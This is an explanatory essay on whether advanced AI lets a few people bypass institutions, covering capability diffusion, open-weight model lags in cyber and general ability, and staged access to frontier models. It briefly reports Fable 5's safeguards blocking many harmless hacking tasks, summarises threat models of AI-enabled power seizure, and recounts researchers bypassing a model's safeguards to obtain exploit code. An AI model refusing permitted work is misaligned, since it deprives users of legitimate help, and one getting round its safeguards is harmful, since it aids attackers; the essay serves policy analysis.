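# Whether advanced AI lets a few people bypass institutions, and the unequal access that could follow

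## The argument and what it depends on

Some writers argue that advanced AI, together with cheaper biotechnology, will let a few people do privately what used to take a hospital, a research laboratory or a government agency. A rich patient might commission a treatment that no hospital offers. A company might run a large research programme with hardly any staff. If only a few people can do such things, they say, those people will gain an advantage, and eventually power, over everyone else. Others reply that AI capabilities spread quickly, that even very rich people still need institutions, and that most people will keep using them.

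Institutions both supply resources and impose conditions. A cancer hospital supplies oncologists, scanners and operating theatres, which almost no patient could assemble alone. But a regulator has to approve its drugs, an ethics committee has to review its experiments on patients, a court can hold it liable for mistakes, and its staff have to keep records that others can check. Institutional bypass means getting a result without the body that normally provides it or controls access to it. A man who pays a private chemist to make an unapproved drug, and injects it at home, has bypassed both the hospital and the regulator. He avoids the delay and possible refusal, but gives up the review. That may be his own affair if the drug can harm only him, but it concerns other people if the work involves a virus that can spread.

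### The argument, premise by premise

The worry rests on five claims, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. AI makes expertise cheap. A model can give a person analysis and planning that once meant paying or persuading specialists.
2. Biotechnology makes some physical work cheap, such as reading the DNA of a tumour.
3. People hold the remaining inputs very unequally.
4. So a few people can act outside regulated systems.
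5. Their advantage grows and becomes power.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes the boldest version of the claim about expertise. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be one to two years away, or considerably further. Such a system would be a very strong AI agent, meaning one that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. A more modest agent might spend an afternoon searching for clinical trials that suit a patient, writing to the investigators and filling in the forms.

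Present systems fall further short of Amodei's description on some tasks than on others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They tested whether agents using frontier models, the most capable models at the time, could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Expertise is therefore becoming easier to get most quickly where the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is often hard for a private person without an institution's specialists.

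On the physical side, one much-discussed case is Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, who organised his own treatment for a bone cancer after running out of standard ones. In *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care*, he reports that sequencing a tumour cell by cell is no longer exotic or impossibly expensive. A team at Houston Methodist Hospital made a vaccine matched to his tumour, which he received six months after it was first discussed. The premise still depends heavily on the word "some", because although reading DNA has become cheap, his care also took spinal surgery, which no model performs. Amodei himself allows that the physical world's response time may limit powerful AI.

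Complementary inputs are everything a user needs besides the model to get a result, including money, staff, data, laboratories and legal permission. Two patients who ask the same chatbot about the same cancer have equal access to the model, but if only one can pay to have the tumour sequenced, their complementary inputs differ. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs similarly distinguish uneven access to AI models and the hardware that runs them from the advantage an actor gains by combining AI with something else it has, such as a government's security apparatus.

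Sijbrandij's advantage came mostly from complementary inputs. According to OpenAI's *From Terminal to Turnaround*, the notice for a talk about him, he used ChatGPT to track and interpret his scans, blood tests and tissue samples alongside his medical team. ChatGPT is publicly available, but few other patients could have matched the data he put into it or the people around him, who included a panel of doctors, a scientific advisory board and a man he called the "CEO" of his health. A cheaper subscription would do little for a patient who cannot get a biopsy. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stress the chatbot's part, and Sijbrandij's own long account mentions AI briefly, as a tool that could help other patients interpret such data. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025), a study of unequal access to AI agents, argues more generally that equal formal access can still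 bring very unequal benefits, because people differ in the skills and knowledge needed to make use of an agent's output.

Sijbrandij mostly stayed inside regulated systems, though he may seem like another example of someone acting outside them. Early on he wanted a targeted chemotherapy from Shasqi, a company that a friend ran and in which he was the largest investor. The drug's clinical trial had closed, so his team applied to the US Food and Drug Administration for a single-patient IND, which allows an unapproved drug to be given to one person. The process moved quickly. Later he became the first patient in the Houston vaccine trial, and he travelled to a German clinic for an experimental radioactive drug. A hospital, clinic or regulator was involved at each stage.

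This is privileged passage, which means getting through an institution's own exceptions faster or more often than others can, without leaving the institution. Single-patient permission is available to other people too, but most of them don't have a friend at the drug company or a team to file the application. Privileged passage and bypass raise different problems and may need different remedies. The complaint about privileged passage is that some people get exceptions more easily, but someone still reviews the risk, whereas a bypass removes the reviewer. The speed with which rich patients get exceptions is therefore poor evidence that they can do without hospitals, and Sijbrandij found it hard even to get his own tumour tissue released to him.

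The step from advantage to power needs the most argument. Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". A private cure does not meet that definition because it doesn't force anyone else to act differently. An advantage becomes power when other people need it, fear it or cannot compete with it.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could let a few people bypass institutions. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever leads such an effort has to persuade the staff that it is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to, and might even seize a government without the support of soldiers or officials. 80,000 Hours adds that some actors might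 become rich enough to "influence or bypass existing institutions". Bypassing institutions here means making a government irrelevant, which goes much further than avoiding a hospital. No one is close to that kind of wealth now. By the organisation's own figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, and it calls its economic routes to concentrated power quite speculative. Getting from a personalised vaccine to that kind of dominance would require each gain to lead to the next faster than rivals could catch up, which the earlier premises don't guarantee.

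### The counterargument

The reply is also a chain of claims:

1. Capabilities spread. Others can soon do what only the leading developer can do today, so a lead rarely lasts long enough to exploit.
2. Institutions hold the remaining inputs. Hospitals have the operating theatres and the tissue samples, and regulators grant the permissions.
3. Most people keep relying on institutions, which therefore keep their money, staff and authority.
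4. So a few people may get unusual results privately without gaining power over everyone else.

Kapoor and colleagues come closest to accepting the whole argument. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities do. In their example, medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether testing could become faster, and they think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Such reform also matters to whether people bypass institutions, because a patient with months to live has a strong reason to look for a way around a process that takes years.

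80,000 Hours argues that AI could concentrate power, but it also lists further reasons why power might stay distributed. AI might turn out less capable than many expect, or using AI to do AI research might bring only a small lead. People who hold power now, including voters and the press in democracies, would resist newcomers if they could see what was happening. Someone tempted to seize power with AI might also fear that the system would turn against them.

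Both sides accept that a model alone is not enough, but they disagree about who holds the other inputs. People and companies have money, while institutions grant legal permission. Institutions also control many of the laboratories, skilled staff and data, though some of these can be bought from them. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far money can buy the other inputs, and the answer will differ between, say, a DNA sequence and a licence to sell a drug.

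### Cheap for everyone, or open to a few

As a dangerous capability becomes widely available, the risk that a few people will gain power from it falls, but the risk of an accident or attack rises. Nobody gains much power from a capability that rivals also have, but more people can use it without review. If only a few can use it, accidents and attacks by strangers are less likely, but those few might use it against everyone else. The same capability therefore cannot pose both risks at full strength at once. Amodei treats them as separate risks: misuse by small actors, mainly with biological and cyber weapons, and misuse by large actors, which could end in totalitarian rule.

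Fear of small actors centres on dual-use capabilities, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Knowing how a virus escapes the immune system helps a vaccine designer and could help an attacker. An AI model's uplift is how much better people do a task with it than with the other tools they have. If novices finish six laboratory tasks out of ten with a model and five with a search engine, the uplift is one task. Uplift does not measure intention, and Amodei gives weight to the related objection that the unskilled attackers who would gain most from AI are often disturbed and erratic, and may never use it well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that competent attempts are rare but takes little comfort from it, because a handful of incidents can do most of the damage, up to a pandemic, and so the first success could be catastrophic.

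The two dangers also call for opposite remedies. 80,000 Hours concedes that the risk of catastrophic biological misuse would be much lower if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities, but it also fears the power this would give that actor.

Timing can make both fears reasonable, and a good deal depends on how a developer releases a model:

- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A university can keep a copy on its own computers, and the developer cannot take it back.
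- A closed model is one that only its developer holds and that others use through the developer's service, if at all, as with a chatbot on a company's website.
- Restricted release makes a model available only to users whom a company or government has approved, such as security firms that have applied for it.
- Internal use is a developer's own use of a model it has not released, for instance to write the code for its successor.

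A group's access lag is the time between a capability first existing and that group being able to use it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, admits approved firms in March, and opens it to paying customers in June, and a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model in December. The lag is two months for the firms, five for the customers, and eleven for anyone who wants a copy that no company controls. Until March the developer has exclusive access, meaning that only one or a few actors can use a decisive capability. By December the concern is instead what people might do with the model unsupervised. The developer's early lead does lasting harm only if the developer uses it to gain a more durable advantage, such as a dominant market position or a further lead in AI research.

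Both dangers can also exist at the same time for different inputs. A model may be free to download while a few owners control the means to use it at scale. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Almost anyone could then carry out a project that needs only knowledge and cheap materials, but not one that needs a large data centre or a hospital's cooperation. The need for permission also constrains people who obey the law, such as a patient who needs a regulator's consent for a lawful treatment, far more than people who ignore it, such as someone planning an attack.

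### Who holds which view

80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but says it is far from guaranteed. Stead and Hobbs fear that most people could lose power in a way nobody can contest or reverse. Amodei fears what both the many and the few could do with AI, and wants government rules to stay narrow until there is stronger evidence of danger. The economist Paul Krugman expects AI to do more harm in the United States than it would in a more equal country, because American wealth and political influence are already so concentrated. He allows, though, that AI might provoke a reaction against the very rich.

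Others, such as Sharp and colleagues, think that AI agents could deepen existing divides or, if capable agents become widely accessible, reduce them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents lose out when they negotiate with stronger ones, but argues that agents could do a lot to reduce online platforms' power over users.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) takes the best-known sceptical position. It places AI alongside electricity and the internet as a transformative technology, not a separate species of superintelligent actor. Sijbrandij, who has more direct experience than most of the theorists, calls his treatment a proof of concept, not a model. He says it "won't scale in its current form", and his foundation is trying to bring parts of it to other patients.

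## How capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

AI capabilities spread quickly, but the progress that lets a small laboratory train last year's best model also lets the largest companies train a better one. Wide access and a lasting lead can therefore exist together, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain with a short mathematical model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. This weakens the counterargument that, because capabilities spread, a lead rarely lasts long enough to exploit.

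### Two effects of the same progress

A developer invests i dollars in training a model. Hardware converts the money into computation, counted in arithmetic operations, and algorithms convert the computation into performance, p. If fₕ stands for the first conversion and fₐ for the second, then

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something useful that performance makes possible, such as solving a coding problem. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability may appear quite suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

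Chips become cheaper for the computation they do, and algorithms need less computation for the same result, so a given investment buys more performance each year. Two effects follow:

- The access effect: the investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, so more people can afford it.
- The performance effect: the performance that a fixed investment buys rises, for everyone.

If all developers can use the same chips and algorithms, performance depends only on how much each one invests. The largest investor always has the best model and reaches every new capability first. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor and the company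 have much better models than the individual's.

Training a model to a given level of performance has become much cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Graphics chips for machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The language model GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

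### A worked example

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has recently improved about sixfold a year. If that rate continued and hardware prices stayed the same, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year.

| Years from now | Cost of training today's capability | What the leader's unchanged $100 million buys, at today's efficiency |
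|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million of training |
| 1 | $17 million | $600 million of training |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $3.6 billion of training |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $21.6 billion of training |

After three years, a group with half a million dollars can train a model that only the leader could train at the start. With the same budget as before, the leader can now train a model that would have cost $21.6 billion then. Its budget is still about 200 times the small group's.

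This doesn't make the leader's model 200 times better, because extra computation usually brings smaller and smaller improvements. If they shrink fast enough, the leader's advantage may eventually matter little.

Under the same assumptions, if efficiency improves g-fold a year, a developer with budget S reaches each capability ln(L/S) ÷ ln(g) years after a leader with budget L. At sixfold a year, a company with $10 million would be about 15 months behind a leader with $100 million. A university group with $1 million would be about two and a half years behind, and a hobbyist with $10,000 just over five. These delays are the same for every capability as long as budgets don't change.

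How far the cost falls depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At the older pace for image recognition, a capability that costs $100 million today would still cost about $6 million after three years. At the sixfold rate, combined with the historical improvement in hardware, it would cost about $160,000.

Using a model is getting cheaper too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of reaching a given score with frontier models on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They attribute the fall to competition as well as better hardware and algorithms. But they also find that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best available performance may still cost a lot.

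### What changes the result

A performance ceiling lets developers who are behind catch up. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing by improving further. The ceiling can also be practical, when better performance is possible but wouldn't be useful. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only twenty commands is no more useful with a speech model that also recognises rare words.

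In what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, however, even a slight lead can bring a large reward, because a model's value comes from beating an opponent. They give algorithmic trading and litigation as examples. A trader with the second-best model may lose to the trader with the best, whereas a patient who wants a pathology report explained only needs a model that is good enough, even if a stranger has a better one. The spread of capabilities therefore helps people who want to get something done without an institution more than it helps people trying to keep up with a rival.

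Leaders can also keep their position after losing their technical advantage. The first company with a good model can build it into products people already use, as Google did when it put its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers may then stay because switching is a nuisance, even if a rival's model is just as good. Early profits can also pay for growth that brings economies of scale later entrants lack. These winner-takes-all effects can keep a market concentrated long after the capability has spread.

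The simplest version of the model holds each budget constant, but the leading companies' budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4, three years later, reportedly cost up to $100 million. More recently, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that money pays for serving customers, so training budgets may have grown at a different rate. But if a leader's training budget grew fourfold a year while a rival's stayed the same, and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the rival's delay would lengthen by about nine months every year.

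Proprietary methods widen the gap further, because they give the leader a better fₐ than anyone else. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips, which their own teams can probably use for less than outside customers pay. Pilz and colleagues add that capable models might speed up research on chips and algorithms, which would increase the advantage of whoever has the most of them.

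Secrets do leak, however. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, and others then work out what it did and copy it. One way to copy is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A comparison from 2026 suggests that followers can move much faster than the worked example implies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the two models score within two points of each other on the index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh as much computation to train. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an elevenfold saving should take about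 16 months. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Moonshot may have tuned its model to the benchmarks. If neither explains the difference, it suggests that Moonshot learned from its competitors, or that efficiency improves faster than sixfold a year.

The release of weights changes the simple model's result the most, because that model assumes people can use only what they train themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, the hobbyist with $10,000 doesn't have to wait five years for training to become affordable, because someone else has already paid for it. Stealing the weights would have the same effect for the thief. People who could never train a model can also use a closed one, but its developer can still charge them, monitor them or cut them off. For someone hoping to act without any institution's permission, the most important date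 is therefore when a good enough open-weight model appears.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI uses its index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Barry, uses a similar index for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests and reports the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it.

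| Measured by | Date | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, averaged from January 2023 | 3.5 months, or 7 index points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, averaged from January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
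| CAISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Scores of the latest models | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

All of these lags are well under a year, but they measure slightly different things. For its first figure, Epoch AI plotted the scores of the best closed and best open-weight models over time, then measured how much later the open-weight line reached each score. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not statistically distinguishable from the closed model's. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. The gap varied a lot around the average. It closed completely for a while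 in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model.

For the May 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, which is a generous standard. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

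AISI compares models on the same tasks and counts the months between their release dates. Its July 2026 tests included 70 short tasks, ranging from what a data analyst might manage to work that needs a specialist. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested models on complete attacks in simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In those simulations, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

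The difference between four and seven months may arise because the tests require different skills. A model that can find a single flaw may still lose track of what it is doing during a long attack. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them a little.

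### Why the figures differ

How far open-weight models appear to lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the tests used. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag was about 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or by accidentally training on the questions, and the developers of open-weight models seem to do it more. The private figure could be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and a faulty setup can make a model perform worse. Even so, anyone relying on an open-weight model for unfamiliar work should probably expect a lag closer to the private figure.

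The testers also disagree about which abilities spread fastest. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, so its lag was shorter in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, with a lag of about four months in general ability and six to seven in cybersecurity, though it measured the two at different times and on different models. These results are too inconsistent to show whether dangerous skills spread faster or slower than others.

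Testers must also decide what counts as having caught up. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete software attacks on its own. About five months later, they found the same kind of ability in Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry estimates a lag a month or two longer for the same model, but he compares scores on an index. A model can pass a threshold, such as producing a working attack unaided, and still score lower on other tests than the first model that passed it.

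Even the release date can be ambiguous, because a developer may offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights to finish safety work. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with an Anthropic model from June, so the lag is four months for people who use Moonshot's service and five for those who want their own copy.

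### Whether the lag is shrinking

The evidence on how the gap is changing is mixed. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, then 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and in December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly between its two measurements, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The comparison of private and public benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its open-weight R1, and has grown since.

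Cloutier and colleagues reach a more dramatic conclusion: in each new era of language models, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous era to match the era's first closed model. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and use different benchmarks for each, because old tests stop distinguishing between models once most models score highly. The result depends partly on their choice of eras, models and tests, which they admit is subjective.

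This need not contradict the steadier figures. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight developers take to match the model that opened each era, while the other studies measure how far those developers are behind the latest leading models. Open-weight developers could match each era's first model sooner than before and still be several months behind if the leading companies have released better models in the meantime.

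In AISI's latest results, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, but neither model completed AISI's hardest test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two newer closed models from OpenAI solved the hardest network AISI had built in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Anyone who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro now has abilities that were at the frontier in June, but the newest closed models can carry out attacks that it may not be able to.

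### Points and months

Epoch AI reported that the 8-point gap of early 2026 amounted to four months, which is shorter than the long-run rate of progress would suggest. It found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Even at 15 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take more than six months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the generous rule for catching up. Under the stricter rule, the lag is six months, close to what the trend would predict. The average gap in points has no such allowance because it is just one score subtracted from another.

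The frontier also moves in jumps. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. OpenAI's best model at the time scored 157.7. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and its lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from about 6 points to nearly 8. The release did not change the lag in months, which measures how long ago the leaders were at Kimi K2.6's level. The gap in points grew because it also reflects the leaders' progress since then.

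If the leaders speed up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a gain of about 15 points over GPT-5.5 Pro in less than seven months. Comparisons across time need some caution because Epoch AI's published score for the same model can change, as it did for OpenAI's o3, which scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data. But if progress has been that fast, a constant four-month lag would now leave open-weight models further behind in ability than in the spring.

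Percentage scores on a single test are even harder to convert into months, because a model can fail most of a test until it acquires one missing skill. In July 2026, for example, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, 44 percentage points below the 76.2% average for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

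Each of these lags also gives only the age of the closed model that an open-weight model can match now. Nobody can yet know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed models. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the large jumps that closed models had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot had largely done so by the autumn, but the next jump may be harder or easier to copy.

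### Downloading a model and running it

A person can download an open-weight model and still lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold in memory. A university or company with a rack of specialised chips can run such a model, and so can anyone willing to rent the chips, but renters again depend on a supplier who might refuse them.

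Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance from a year or less before. According to a fuller text of the finding preserved by Longterm Wiki, the best models of up to 40 billion parameters that fit on a single top-end gaming card costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind. Epoch AI added that the lag in real use may be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The finding is now more than a year old, and both the frontier and the small models have changed since, so it is a better guide to the typical delay than to what a gaming card can run today.

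When people do rent computing power, the prices are often low. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus, a closed model, cost $15.17 per task and GLM, an open-weight one, cost $6.12. For work within their abilities, open-weight models can be both cheaper than closed ones and free of a developer's control.

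None of these measurements includes models that developers have built but not released. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low, since leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The published lags start when a closed model reaches the tests, so the full access lag also includes any months the developer used the model internally before then.

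## Who gets the strongest models first

In 2026 a new frontier model usually reached its developer's own staff first, then government testers, then approved organisations, and finally the public. Money alone was not enough to get earlier access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, approved users of the company's strongest model in April paid $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) they sent it and $125 for every million it generated. Many private individuals could have afforded that, but Anthropic admitted only organisations it had chosen. So far, the few who get early access are mostly institutions and the people who work in them, not rich individuals acting alone.

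### One model's path

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who defend software against hackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates for the stages of the model's release.

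| Stage | Who decided | When |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Anthropic | Until 9 June |
| Government testing | Anthropic, together with US and UK agencies | The weeks before 9 June |
| Approved partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic, then also the US government | 9 to 12 June, and from 26 June for some US organisations |
| General release with safeguards (Fable 5) | Anthropic, then also the US government | 9 to 12 June, and from 1 July |
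| Comparable open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Moonshot | November |

Partners and the public got this model on the same day, though in different versions. Approved partners had the previous model, Claude Mythos Preview, for about nine weeks before Fable 5 gave everyone else abilities of that class. But Fable's safeguards block most hacking tasks, including many harmless ones. In December, eight months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic still reserved its most capable cybersecurity version for users it had vetted.

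### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in early April as a way to secure widely used software before attackers had models as good as Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

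On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most partners, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria are reasonable for protecting the public, but they favour organisations that are already large or that many others depend on.

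OpenAI built a similar system. In April it released GPT-5.4 Cyber, a model tuned for security work, to customers who verified their identity, and in May it launched Daybreak, as CyberScoop reported. By late June it had access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also describes a programme for security companies such as Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which can build a model into the products they sell, so that their customers benefit from it without being able to use it directly.

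In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research, which refuse far fewer requests. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95% of advanced hacking requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2% through Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that individuals as well as organisations can apply for access, subject to identity checks, monitoring and a legal declaration about how they will use the model.

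Because GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, much of Red users' advantage comes from what they are allowed to do with the model. Two people may pay for access to nearly the same model and get very different help from it because the developer trusts one of them more.

### The government joins the decision

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which partners got their strongest models first. Mythos Preview changed the Trump administration's approach to AI oversight. The administration had spent its first year dismantling the previous government's AI safety measures, but by spring the White House was preparing to vet new models itself, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The Commerce Department also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models.

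Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials assess a model's hacking ability through a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

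- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

A developer that follows the whole process therefore lets officials use a model before any bank or software company does. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so in principle it could widen early access as well as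 control it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The directive gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic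 had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

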